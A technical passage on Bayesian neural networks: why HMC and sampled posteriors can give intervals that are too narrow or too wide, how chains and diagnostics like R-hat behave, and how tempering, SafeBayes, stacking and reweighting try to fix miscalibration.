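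Other evidence suggests that HMC's confidence does fall on unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other datasets. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random image from the other dataset. HMC scored 0.857 against CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against house numbers, while ensembles scored 0.853 on both. A specialized detector scored 0.882 and 0.991 on the same tests.

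More recent tests of sampled posteriors also measure how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Sommer and Rügamer cite a 2025 experiment by Duffield and colleagues, who sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3 during fine-tuning. The sampled model's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning, but its loss on English text was slightly higher (4.40 against 4.20). Their sampler was stochastic gradient HMC, so the result may not carry over to full HMC. AUROC also depends only on how the model ranks inputs, so a model that gives 99% confidence to familiar inputs and 95% to unfamiliar ones can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly overconfident.

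### Cooling, and a prior for unseen directions

Cooling the posterior can restore some of the lost accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and tested it on digits with heavy noise. Ordinary training gave nearly 60% accuracy, while a single HMC draw gave only about 20%. Sampling at $T = 0.001$ removed this difference.

This works because cooling narrows the prior as well as the likelihood, so at $T = 0.001$ the unconstrained weights are about 30 times smaller than at $T = 1$. Raising only the likelihood to a power would not shrink them, because the likelihood does not depend on them.

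Cooling the posterior helps mostly with noisy inputs. In the *Dangers* experiments, $T = 0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise on MNIST, hurt on brightened and striped digits, and made little difference on average. On CIFAR-10, cooling significantly worsened results on the uncorrupted photographs. In regression, it would also narrow the intervals in gaps in the training data, where they should be wide.

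Izmailov and colleagues instead propose a prior that shrinks only the weights that the data leave unconstrained. Called EmpCov, it gives each first-layer unit's weights the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \kappa\hat\Sigma + \epsilon I\big)$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\kappa$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda$, the prior variance is $\kappa\lambda + \epsilon$, and where the inputs never vary it is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the random input from the 100 border pixels has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

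With EmpCov, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov helped little without a second prior that restricted the sum of each filter's weights. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC remained worse than ordinary training. EmpCov also hurt performance in a test where ten extra pixels revealed the class of every training digit but not of the test digits. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0%, and its log-likelihood from −0.60 to −1.15. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights.

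EmpCov also assumes that variation absent from the training data does not affect the outcome. This is reasonable for border pixels, but it can make regression intervals too narrow. Suppose the model in the thermometer example is linear and the outcome depends only on the first reading, with a true weight of 1. Plentiful training data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The second thermometer then fails and reads 0 while the first reads 1, so the true outcome is 1. With a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, the posterior prediction is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the 95% interval runs from −0.89 to 1.89. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the prediction is still 0.5, but the 95% interval is only ±0.014 and excludes the true outcome. A single network trained with weight decay also predicts 0.5, with no indication that the prediction is unreliable.

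## Several modes, and chains that reach only some of them

The failures described so far would occur even with perfect draws from the posterior. In practice, draws come from chains of limited length, and a neural-network posterior can have many modes. A chain that explores only some of them may give intervals that are too narrow. Missing the others may also make no difference, because many modes give exactly the same predictions.

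### Modes that give the same function

Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer with $H$ units has $H!$ equivalent orderings. With tanh units, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the number by $2^H$. One layer of 50 tanh units therefore has about $3 \times 10^{79}$ equivalent weight settings for almost every function.

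The usual independent Gaussian prior gives all these copies the same density, so the posterior has the same shape around each. Two chains in different copies sample different weights but the same distribution over functions. Averaging over one copy gives the exact posterior predictive distribution, so a chain that stays in one copy does not make the predictive intervals narrower.

### Modes that give different functions

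Other modes correspond to different explanations of the data, such as one curve that rises through a gap between training points and another that falls through it. Suppose that at some input the posterior for the function value has two equally probable modes, centered on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. By the law of total variance, the full posterior has variance $0.04 + 1 = 1.04$ and standard deviation 1.02.

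A chain that stays in the upper mode gives a standard deviation of 0.2 and a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.39. That interval contains 95% of the upper mode and almost none of the lower one, so it contains about 48% of the posterior. The correct central 95% interval runs from −1.33 to 1.33. Summarizing draws from both modes with a mean and a standard deviation also gives the wrong width, because the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations runs from −2 to 2 and contains almost the whole posterior.

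R-hat is designed to expose disagreement of this kind. For long chains, with $W$ the average variance within a chain and $V_b$ the variance of the chains' means,

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{W + V_b}{W}}$$

With one chain in each mode, $W = 0.04$ and $V_b = 2$ (the sample variance of −1 and +1), so R-hat is about 7. Izmailov and colleagues use a version without the square root and with a correction for the number of chains, which gives 76. The table moves the two modes closer together and keeps each one's standard deviation at 0.2:

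| Mode centers | Standard deviation of full posterior | Share of posterior in one chain's 95% interval | R-hat, one chain in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.22 | 89% | 1.2 |
| ±0.2 | 0.28 | 72% | 1.7 |
| ±0.4 | 0.45 | 49% | 3.0 |
| ±1 | 1.02 | 48% | 7.1 |

R-hat responds only to modes that some chain has found. If both chains are in the upper mode, it is close to 1 even though the interval is half as reliable as it should be. When each chain is equally likely to end in either mode, two chains end in the same one 50% of the time, four chains 12.5% and ten chains 0.2%. Chains are more likely to miss a mode that is hard to reach. If only one starting point in ten leads to it, four chains all miss it 66% of the time, even if it holds half of the posterior probability.

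A single chain can show no sign of trouble even when it has sampled only one mode. Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, ran one NUTS chain on a classifier with 20 weights. The run had no numerical errors, and its 1,000 draws carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. But they warn that the draws describe one local mode and should not be taken for the true posterior, which may have several. The draws were still an adequate reference for their purposes, because the method they were testing is also local.

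### Do HMC chains agree?

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for three chains on CIFAR-10 and three on the IMDB film reviews, for both the predicted class probabilities and the weights. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

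With their formula and three chains, a value of 1.1 means the variance of the chains' means is 7.5% of the variance within a chain, so pooling the chains would increase the standard deviation by less than 4%. One chain therefore gave nearly the same uncertainty as three for nine in ten predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10.

The large R-hat values for some weights may be harmless. Most weights have a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior, so every chain covers the same range and R-hat stays low. The weights with large values are probably those that the data constrain. If one chain uses a unit to detect edges and another uses the same unit for something else, R-hat for that unit's weights is large even when the two networks are reordered copies of each other. R-hat would also be large if the chains had found different functions, so R-hat for weights cannot distinguish the two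 cases.

Two further observations suggest that barriers between modes did not confine the chains much. For the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one long chain. Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior density on a plane through three draws from the same chain, taken 50 iterations apart. The draws lay on three peaks that looked isolated on that plane, but the chain had evidently moved between them through other dimensions. They infer that paths of high density connect regions with quite different predictions.

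One chain chose the same class as the average of the other two on 94% of the original test photographs but only 86% of the corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues concede that no diagnostic can guarantee convergence, since regions that no chain finds could hold most of the probability.

### Bushnaq's objection

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, a comment written about four years after the HMC study, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the study's chains did not cover the posterior properly. He starts from a theory that networks generalize because their architecture assigns exponentially more weight settings to simple functions than to complex ones. Most of the posterior should then lie in large basins of simple functions that predict well, and exact Bayesian averaging should predict at least as well as ordinary training. Since the study's averaging predicted worse,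 he concludes that the sampler was at fault.

He also suggests how the mixing tests could miss the fault. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and many weight settings give the same function. Chains could jump quickly between basins and spend too much time in the small ones, yet still agree in function space. He takes the large R-hat values for some weights as a sign of this.

His premise is wrong for ordinary test data, where HMC beat ordinary training on both the photographs and the film reviews. HMC lost its lead only on the corrupted photographs, and it did worse than ordinary training when the corruption was severe. The theorem that Bayesian averaging is optimal does not apply to such images, because it assumes that test data come from the same source as the training data. The weights that the training data leave unconstrained can also explain the loss, even if the sampler worked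 correctly.

His point about the diagnostics does not depend on that premise. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and another 10%, but every chain spends half its time in each. The chains agree, so R-hat is 1, yet the pooled predictions give the small basin five times the weight it should have.

The best reply is that a working HMC sampler cannot go on doing this. The acceptance rule makes the traffic between any two basins balance:

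$$P(A)\, r_{A \to B} = P(B)\, r_{B \to A}$$

Here $P$ is a basin's posterior probability and $r$ is the chance per iteration of moving from one basin to the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a chain in the small basin must be nine times as likely to leave as a chain in the large one. A chain that jumps often therefore spends the right share of its time in each basin. If the shares are wrong, jumps must be rare, which is the opposite of what Bushnaq describes. Prediction also doesn't require full mixing in weight space, because chains in reordered copies of the same region make the same predictions.

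The reply also has a weak point, because the balance governs long runs and each CIFAR-10 chain had only 240 iterations after burn-in. The algorithm skips the acceptance test during burn-in, so the balance did not hold while the chains were settling into their regions. If jumps between regions were rare after that, the time a chain spent in each still depended on where it started. All three chains started from random weights, so they could share a bias that R-hat would not detect. The accuracy and log-likelihood of the pooled draws rose slowly with longer burn-in and levelled off at about 50 iterations. This is some evidence that the chains had settled, but both measures would also level off if the chains had settled in the wrong region.

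Only an independent reference could show whether the chains sampled the posterior faithfully. Foong and colleagues had one for their networks with a single hidden layer, whose HMC predictions nearly matched those of an exact Gaussian process. Izmailov and colleagues had none for a 20-layer ResNet. Their chains' accuracy makes it unlikely that most draws came from basins that generalize poorly. But the chains may still have drawn from such basins too often, so some of HMC's underconfidence on photographs could come from the chains and not from the posterior.

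### Why HMC is slow on ReLU networks

How much of the posterior a chain covers also depends on how many of its proposals the acceptance test lets through. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, show that ReLU units lower that number. A ReLU unit switches on or off as its input crosses zero, and at that point the gradient of $U$ with respect to the weights jumps. A leapfrog step uses the gradients at its two ends. If the unit switches partway through, after a time $\varepsilon_1$ with a time $\varepsilon_2$ still to go, the energy error of the step is approximately

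$$\Delta H \approx \frac{\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1}{2}\; r \cdot \big(\nabla U^{+} - \nabla U^{-}\big)$$

where $r$ is the momentum and $\nabla U^{-}$ and $\nabla U^{+}$ are the gradients just before and just after the switch.

For example, let $U$ be flat for $w < 0$ and equal to $w$ for $w > 0$. A puck that starts at $w = -0.02$ with momentum 1 and takes a step of size 0.1 ends at $w = 0.08$ with momentum 0.95. Its energy rises from 0.5 to 0.531, and the formula gives an increase of 0.03. Halving the step size roughly halves this kind of error, while for a smooth $U$ it cuts the one-step error to about an eighth.

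The method still samples the correct distribution, because the leapfrog steps remain reversible and preserve volume, but it rejects more proposals or needs smaller steps. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen analyze a model with $d$ independent weights whose log-densities have kinks, and find that the step size must shrink in proportion to $d^{-1/2}$, compared with $d^{-1/4}$ for smooth models. With 100 times as many weights, steps must be 10 times smaller, compared with about 3 times smaller for smooth models. The most efficient acceptance rate is 45%, compared with 65% for smooth models.

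The kinks in ReLU can indirectly make intervals too narrow. On a fixed computing budget, the sampler accepts fewer moves for a ReLU network than for a smooth one, and a chain that has moved less tends to show less variation between its draws. Izmailov and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish, a similar but smooth function, and found that acceptance rates rose without hurting performance. In regression, the swap may have a drawback, because smoother units raise the risk that the prior is smoother than the true function.

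### Chains that start from trained networks

Randomly started chains can get stuck in regions of low probability, and long chains take more time than most researchers have. In 2024, Emanuel Sommer and colleagues proposed the Bayesian deep ensemble, which replaces one long chain with many short ones. The analyst trains several networks from different random weights, as for a deep ensemble, then starts a NUTS chain from each trained network and pools the draws. Training quickly brings each chain to a region that fits the data, and the different random weights make the chains likely to reach different modes.

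NUTS accounted for most of the computation. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, found that it nearly always used close to its limit of 1,024 gradient evaluations per draw. They replaced it with a sampler that moves at constant speed, so the gradient and a little random noise change only its direction. This sampler takes two gradient evaluations per step and has no acceptance test, so the step size has to be chosen to keep its bias small.

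The procedure starts a chain from each trained network, usually 12 in all. Each chain takes 40,000 warm-up steps while a tuning rule adjusts the step size to meet a gradually smaller energy error target. It uses another 10,000 steps to estimate how far the sampler should travel before noise has completely changed its direction. It then takes 10,000 sampling steps and keeps every tenth, giving 1,000 draws. Each chain uses 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1.1 million for NUTS.

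Without a long warm-up, the intervals can be too narrow. A trained network lies near a peak of the posterior density, but in many dimensions hardly any of the probability is near the peak. In a round Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions, almost every draw is about 100 standard deviations from the center. A chain that has not yet moved that far out varies too little.

The table compares the methods on six regression datasets, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. It shows the average log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) and the sampling time in minutes, which comes on top of the time for training the networks:

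| Dataset | Deep ensemble | NUTS chains | Microcanonical chains | Minutes, NUTS | Minutes, microcanonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
| Yacht | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

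Both samplers beat the deep ensemble on every dataset. Part of the gain comes from more accurate predictions rather than better intervals. On the energy data, for example, the root-mean-square error was 0.120 for the ensemble and 0.034 for the microcanonical chains. Sommer and colleagues checked the coverage of credible intervals at several levels and describe the two samplers' calibration as comparable. The samplers share a prior, a likelihood and a set of starting points, so any error from those sources would affect both.

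A deep ensemble has one network per mode and no variation within modes. In the example with modes at −1 and +1, this hardly matters, because two networks at the peaks have a standard deviation of 1 and the full posterior has a standard deviation of 1.02. If the modes were at −0.05 and +0.05, the ensemble's standard deviation would be 0.05 and the posterior's 0.21. Sommer and Rügamer's airfoil example looks like the second case. They needed 35 trained networks to match the log-likelihood of one sampled chain of 1,000 draws, and training the networks took longer than sampling the chain.

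Running more chains helps some networks much more than others. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, a convolutional network with 7,452 weights had an average accuracy of 76.7% with one microcanonical chain and 88.5% with ten. A network with 61,706 weights averaged 91.9% with one chain and 92.5% with ten. The smaller gain in the larger network fits the finding of Izmailov and colleagues that one long chain did nearly as well as several in a large network. Modes may connect better as networks grow. However, a text classifier with 55,778 weights does not fit this pattern, since pooling its eight chains raised the log-likelihood from −0.583 to −0.481.

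The chains in these ensembles have not converged by the usual standards, even within their own regions. Sommer and colleagues split each chain into four parts, compared the parts, and found R-hat values lower than those for NUTS but still well above 1.1. They accept that starting from trained networks biases the draws, in exchange for stability.

### Small batches

Each gradient in these methods uses the full dataset, which is impractical when the dataset is large. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, computed the gradient on a small batch instead and used the batch's randomness in place of the added noise. They prove that this leaves the distribution correct, in the limit of small steps, if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. In real networks the noise is stronger in some directions than in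 others, which makes the sampler drift away from the posterior.

One correction for uneven gradient noise keeps a running estimate of the noise for each weight and rescales the weights to make the noise roughly equal. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian test problem with strongly uneven, correlated noise, this reduced the squared bias from 0.50 to 0.055, still far above the full-data sampler's 0.0001.

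Large networks needed a second change, because too big a step can send a chain into regions of extremely low likelihood. The sampler tracks the typical energy error and cancels any step whose error is above the 98th percentile. This deterministic cutoff only prevents such extreme moves and does not preserve the posterior as HMC's random acceptance test does.

For a ResNet with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, the method scored a log-likelihood of −0.260 and a Brier score of 0.126, compared with −0.303 and 0.155 for a deep ensemble. A small-batch sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size did about as well, at −0.258 and 0.126. For an image transformer with 22 million weights, the new method had the best log-likelihood, at −0.771 against −0.986 for the ensemble. On the small energy dataset, its log-likelihood was 2.02, below the 2.20 that the full-data version reached with the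 same number of passes through the data. Together with the well-calibrated 73-million-weight network, these results suggest that sampling at this size is practical, but they do not establish that the draws come from the right distribution.

### Why equal weights are not the posterior

All these ensembles give each chain the same weight. If the chains do not cross between modes, the weight of a mode is then the share of chains that ended up there, which depends on the random starting weights and the optimizer. In the posterior, a mode's weight is its probability mass. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, approximate each mode by a Gaussian, which gives mode $k$ the weight

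$$c_k = \frac{e^{-U(w_k)}\,\det(H_k)^{-1/2}}{\sum_j e^{-U(w_j)}\,\det(H_j)^{-1/2}}$$

where $w_k$ is the location of the peak and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ there. The first factor is the height of the peak and the second is proportional to its volume.

In high dimensions, a mode's volume usually affects its mass more than its peak height does. Suppose the mode that predicts −1 has a peak 7.4 times as high as the mode that predicts +1, but is 10% narrower in each of 100 directions. Its volume is smaller by a factor of $0.9^{100} = 0.000027$, so it has about 0.0002 times the mass of the other mode. The posterior interval is therefore almost the same as that of the mode that predicts +1, 0.61 to 1.39. Two chains with equal weights, one in each mode, give an interval of −1.33 to 1.33, which is 3.4 times as wide.

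Weighting the chains equally can also make intervals too narrow. If the two modes have equal mass but nine of ten chains land in the upper one, the pooled 95% interval runs from −1.13 to 1.38 and contains about 86% of the posterior.

In principle, an analyst could compute $c_k$ and reweight the chains, but the formula is too crude for a neural network. It assumes that $U$ curves upward in every direction at each peak and that a Gaussian describes the surroundings well, while real posteriors have long curved ridges. Egéa and colleagues bound the error by a term proportional to $13\,d^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$, for $d$ weights and $n$ observations. The error is a distance that can never exceed 1.41, yet even with only 100 weights and the remaining constants set to 1, the term stays above 1 until $n$ exceeds 169 million.

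Stacking, which Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari and Andrew Gelman proposed in 2022 for chains that do not mix, chooses the weights by how well they predict. For each observation $i$, the analyst estimates the probability density $p_k(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$ that chain $k$ would have given to the outcome if that observation had been left out of the data. Importance sampling can approximate this from the existing draws. The weights $\omega_k$ are then the non-negative numbers adding up to one that maximize

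$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, p_k(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$$

For example, take two chains and 100 observations. For 70 of the observations, the first chain gives the outcome a density of 1 and the second gives 0.2. For the other 30, the densities are reversed. Stacking assigns the first chain a weight of 0.8, for a total log score of −42.9. Equal weights give −51.1.

If these densities were the likelihoods of the two modes and the modes had equal volume and prior density, the posterior would make the first mode $5^{40}$ times as probable as the second and give it practically all the weight. The posterior's score would then be −48.3, worse than stacking's. A large dataset pushes the posterior toward a single mode even when neither mode is right for all the data, whereas stacking keeps both. Keeping both is an advantage when the model is misspecified, but when the model is right,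 stacking gives up the posterior's coverage guarantee for weights that depend on a limited number of observations.

Stacking also removes the dependence on how many chains reach each mode. If nine identical chains sit in one mode and a tenth in another, the nine together get the same weight that a single chain there would get. Stacking cannot give weight to a mode that no chain has found. It may also work poorly for large networks, where removing one observation can change the posterior so much that importance sampling becomes unreliable. The analyst can score the chains on held-out data instead. Either way, the weights reflect performance only where there are observations, so two modes that differ only in a gap between the observations score the same.

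### What remains unsolved

Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of computation. To explore more of the posterior, they recommend running many parallel chains that start from trained networks. They think deep ensembles are a good source of these starting points but approximate the posterior only in special cases.

They criticize both kinds of diagnostic that Izmailov and colleagues used. Comparing weights is not very informative when many weight settings give the same function, and comparing functions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike. They call for diagnostics designed for neural networks but do not name any that would be adequate.

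Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predicting with all the draws can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with a single network, even with parallel processing. They recommend saving most of the draws to disk and then distilling them into a smaller set, with weights that could also correct an imbalance between modes. A few draws are enough for a mean prediction but can still give unreliable interval limits, because only two or three of every 100 draws lie beyond each end of a 95% interval.

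## Reweighting the data and correcting intervals afterwards

Correcting a noise model or a prior requires knowing what is wrong with it, but often an analyst knows only that the intervals miss too many held-out outcomes. The analyst can still reduce the data's influence on the posterior, choose the distribution over weights by how well it predicts, or widen the finished intervals until they contain the intended share of outcomes.

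### A likelihood exponent below 1

The first remedy raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and leaves the prior alone:

$$p_\eta(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{\eta}\, p(w)$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $\eta = 0$ it is the prior. For a single weight with $n$ observations, noise standard deviation $\sigma$ and prior standard deviation $\alpha$, the posterior variance is

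$$\Big(\frac{\eta n}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big)^{-1}$$

If the prior is weak, an exponent of 0.25 quadruples the function's posterior variance, which doubles its standard deviation. The noise term in the prediction stays at the assumed $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, doubling a posterior standard deviation of 0.4 raises the predictive standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.85. Where plentiful data have reduced the posterior standard deviation to 0.02, doubling it raises the predictive standard deviation only from 0.301 to 0.303, so the interval hardly changes.

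The exponent can therefore correct intervals for the function without correcting intervals for new observations. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, give the ideal exponent for a Gaussian mean as the squared ratio of the assumed to the real noise standard deviation. This is 0.04 in the earlier example, where the assumed noise is 0.1 and the real noise is 0.5. With this exponent, the interval for the constant contains the true value 95% of the time instead of 30%, but coverage of new observations rises only to 34%.

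An analyst who can compute this ratio knows the real noise level and would do better to correct $\sigma$. The exponent is more useful when errors are correlated. In the example with 10 groups of 10 observations, the noise level was right, but the 100 observations carried only as much information as 18 independent ones. An exponent of 0.18 restores 95% coverage for the constant and leaves the intervals for new observations about right.

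If the prior causes the overconfidence, an exponent below 1 makes coverage worse. For the single weight with a true value of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5, 10 observations gave 42% coverage. Setting $\eta = 0.25$ makes the interval about 1.5 times as wide but moves its center from 1.43 to 0.77, and coverage falls to practically zero. The exponent also has little effect in a gap in the training data, where the prior sets the width.

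### A posterior that drifts toward large models

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) constructed an example of a subtler fault than understated noise. Their model contains the true regression function and is wrong only in assuming that the noise has the same size everywhere. They published a shorter account in 2017.

In the main experiment, a fair coin toss decides whether each observation is "easy", meaning that every input and the output are exactly zero. Otherwise, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with variance 1/20. The analyst considers linear regressions with 0 to 50 inputs, gives each size a prior probability, and infers a single noise variance from the data. The best model in this family uses the first four inputs and a noise variance of 1/40,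 the average over the two types of observation.

The posterior moved to ever larger models as data arrived instead of settling on four inputs. Until about 100 observations, its squared prediction error was roughly three times that of the best model. The posterior was also overconfident, because its actual squared error was larger than the error it implied. It recovered eventually, but more slowly when the largest model had 100 inputs instead of 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant, the same analysis worked very well.

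The easy points lie exactly on the true function, but they cause the trouble because a mixture of overly large models can imitate noise that varies with the input. A regression with 50 inputs follows the noisy points closely, so its estimate of the noise variance is small. When all inputs are zero, the coefficients have no effect and the predicted variance equals that small estimate, which suits the noiseless easy points. Elsewhere, uncertainty about the 50 coefficients adds variance. No single regression in the family can vary its predicted variance with the input, so the average over the posterior has a better log-likelihood than the best single regression, even though its predicted means are wrong.

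Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the model and prior were right, the average would beat a regression drawn from the prior by $K$ or more log units with probability at most $e^{-K}$. After about 90 observations, it beat the best regression by more than 30 units, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion. They took this as clear evidence that something in the model or prior was wrong.

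### SafeBayes

An exponent below 1 stops the drift if it is small enough. Choosing it by the usual Bayesian criterion, the probability of the data averaged over the posterior, fails because that criterion rewards the same mixtures. In the experiments it picked exponents close to 1. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the observations in order and chooses the exponent that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\eta(w \mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big]$$

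where $D_{i-1}$ contains the first $i-1$ observations. The Bayesian criterion averages the densities before taking the logarithm, and SafeBayes averages the logarithms. Suppose two equally probable draws give the next outcome densities of 1.6 and 0.2. The Bayesian loss is $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ and the SafeBayes loss is 0.57. If both draws gave a density of 0.9, both losses would be 0.11. SafeBayes therefore penalizes disagreement between draws, and a mixture cannot score better than its members do on average.

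In the experiment with 50 inputs, SafeBayes usually chose an exponent near 0.4. It found the right model size quickly, and its squared error was far smaller than that of the ordinary posterior. With a correct model, it did only slightly worse than the ordinary posterior, and in one experiment it did better. The true coefficients in that experiment were much smaller than is typical under the prior, so giving the prior more weight happened to help.

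SafeBayes aims at the best regression in the family, but that regression still assumes constant noise. Its noise variance is 1/40, so its 95% intervals contain all of the easy points but only about 83% of the noisy ones. A noise variance that depends on the input would fix this directly. Grünwald's proof that SafeBayes converges requires bounded ratios between the densities in the model, a condition Gaussian regression does not satisfy. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose the data to make Bayesian inference fail, and they leave open how often real data behave this way.

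Computation is the main obstacle for neural networks. The main experiments used 25 exponents, from 1 down to 1/256. Each exponent needs a new posterior for every observation, so 100 observations require 2,500 posteriors. In linear regression, each posterior has a formula, but 2,500 HMC fits at one minute each would take about 42 hours.

### Other rules for choosing the exponent

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other rules for choosing the exponent. One, by Holmes and Walker, matches the information that the data would provide if the model were right. Another, by Lyddon and colleagues, matches the spread of a bootstrap distribution. The third, by Syring and Martin, targets coverage. It draws bootstrap copies of the dataset, computes a credible region for each, counts how many regions contain the original estimate, and adjusts the exponent until 95% do.

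The regression test had four inputs and noise whose standard deviation was 0.01, 0.1 or 1 depending on the first input. The second test estimated the improvement in a diagnostic measurement above which patients tend to feel better, using logistic regression with the wrong curve. The table gives the coverage of 95% regions in the most severe version of each test:

| Rule | Regression, 100 observations | Regression, 400 observations | Logistic, 100 observations | Logistic, 400 observations |
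|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap coverage | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Information matching | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Bootstrap spread | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

In the regression, only the rule that targets coverage achieved the intended coverage. It gave an exponent of about 0.53, while the rule based on bootstrap spread gave 2.45 with 100 observations, which narrowed regions that were already too small. The rules differed less when the misspecification was milder or the noise was heavy-tailed.

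A single exponent cannot be right for every quantity. In the earlier straight-line example with noisy outer inputs, the sandwich variance of the slope was 1.7 times the posterior variance, but the two variances agreed for the intercept. An exponent of 0.59 corrects the slope's interval but makes the intercept's too wide, with 99% coverage. If the middle inputs are noisy instead, the slope needs an exponent of about 3.2.

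Every rule failed in the logistic test, and more data made the failure worse. With 400 observations, the estimate was typically off by 0.5, while the intervals under the bootstrap-coverage rule extended only about 0.35 to either side. An exponent widens the posterior but does not correct an estimate that converges to the wrong value. To fix this, Wu and Martin replaced the logistic likelihood with a loss that counts wrongly classified patients. The bootstrap-coverage rule then gave 96% coverage, with intervals nearly three times as long, and SafeBayes gave 62%.

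All of these figures are for parameters. Wu and Martin did not test coverage of new observations, which they suggest as a question for later work. There is also no proof that the bootstrap-coverage rule works in general.

### Why networks seemed to need the opposite

Researchers who tuned temperatures for neural networks mostly preferred cold posteriors, which count the data more than once. This is compatible with the case for exponents below 1, because the ideal exponent depends on how the model misstates the noise. It is below 1 when the model understates the noise and above 1 when the model overstates it, as the softmax likelihood does for photographs with carefully checked labels.

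Some of the evidence for cooling comes from approximate methods, where cooling compensates for the approximation. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) analyzes mean-field variational inference in linear networks with one hidden layer. The method balances fit to the data against a penalty for departing from the prior, and in wide networks the penalty dominates. Suppose there are 100 observations with noise variance 1, ten standardized and uncorrelated inputs, and a least-squares coefficient vector of length 1. By the paper's formulas, the wide-network limit of the exact posterior predicts 91% of the least-squares value, while the mean-field method predicts zero at every input once there are more than 1,000 hidden units.

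Cooling the likelihood restores the influence of the data, but with 100,000 units the temperature must fall below 0.1 before the mean prediction responds. Zhang and Randrianarisoa also consider temperatures that fall as a power of the width, which can recover either the mean or the variance of the exact limit, but never both. A temperature tuned for a variational network is therefore poor evidence about the temperature an HMC posterior needs.

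The measure used for tuning matters too. Most of the network studies judged temperatures by accuracy or log-likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing the exponent by cross-validated log-likelihood worked very badly on their data, while cross-validated squared error worked well. The faulty posterior looked good only on log-likelihood. The usual tuning procedure could therefore miss the same kind of fault in a network.

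There is little direct evidence for HMC. In the film-review test of Izmailov and colleagues, temperatures above 1 did not improve accuracy or log-likelihood. None of the HMC studies of regression networks described earlier measured coverage with an exponent below 1, which would settle the question for intervals.

### Posteriors fitted to predict well

Ordinary and reweighted posteriors both narrow as data accumulate, even when no setting of the weights describes the data. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a distribution that stays spread out in that case. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $q$ over weights that minimizes

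$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior $p(w)$. The predictively oriented version moves the logarithm outside the average:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first objective scores each setting of the weights separately, and the second scores the averaged prediction, as stacking does for a fixed set of chains. Both distributions concentrate on the true weights when the model is right, but the second converges to the mixture that predicts best when the model is wrong.

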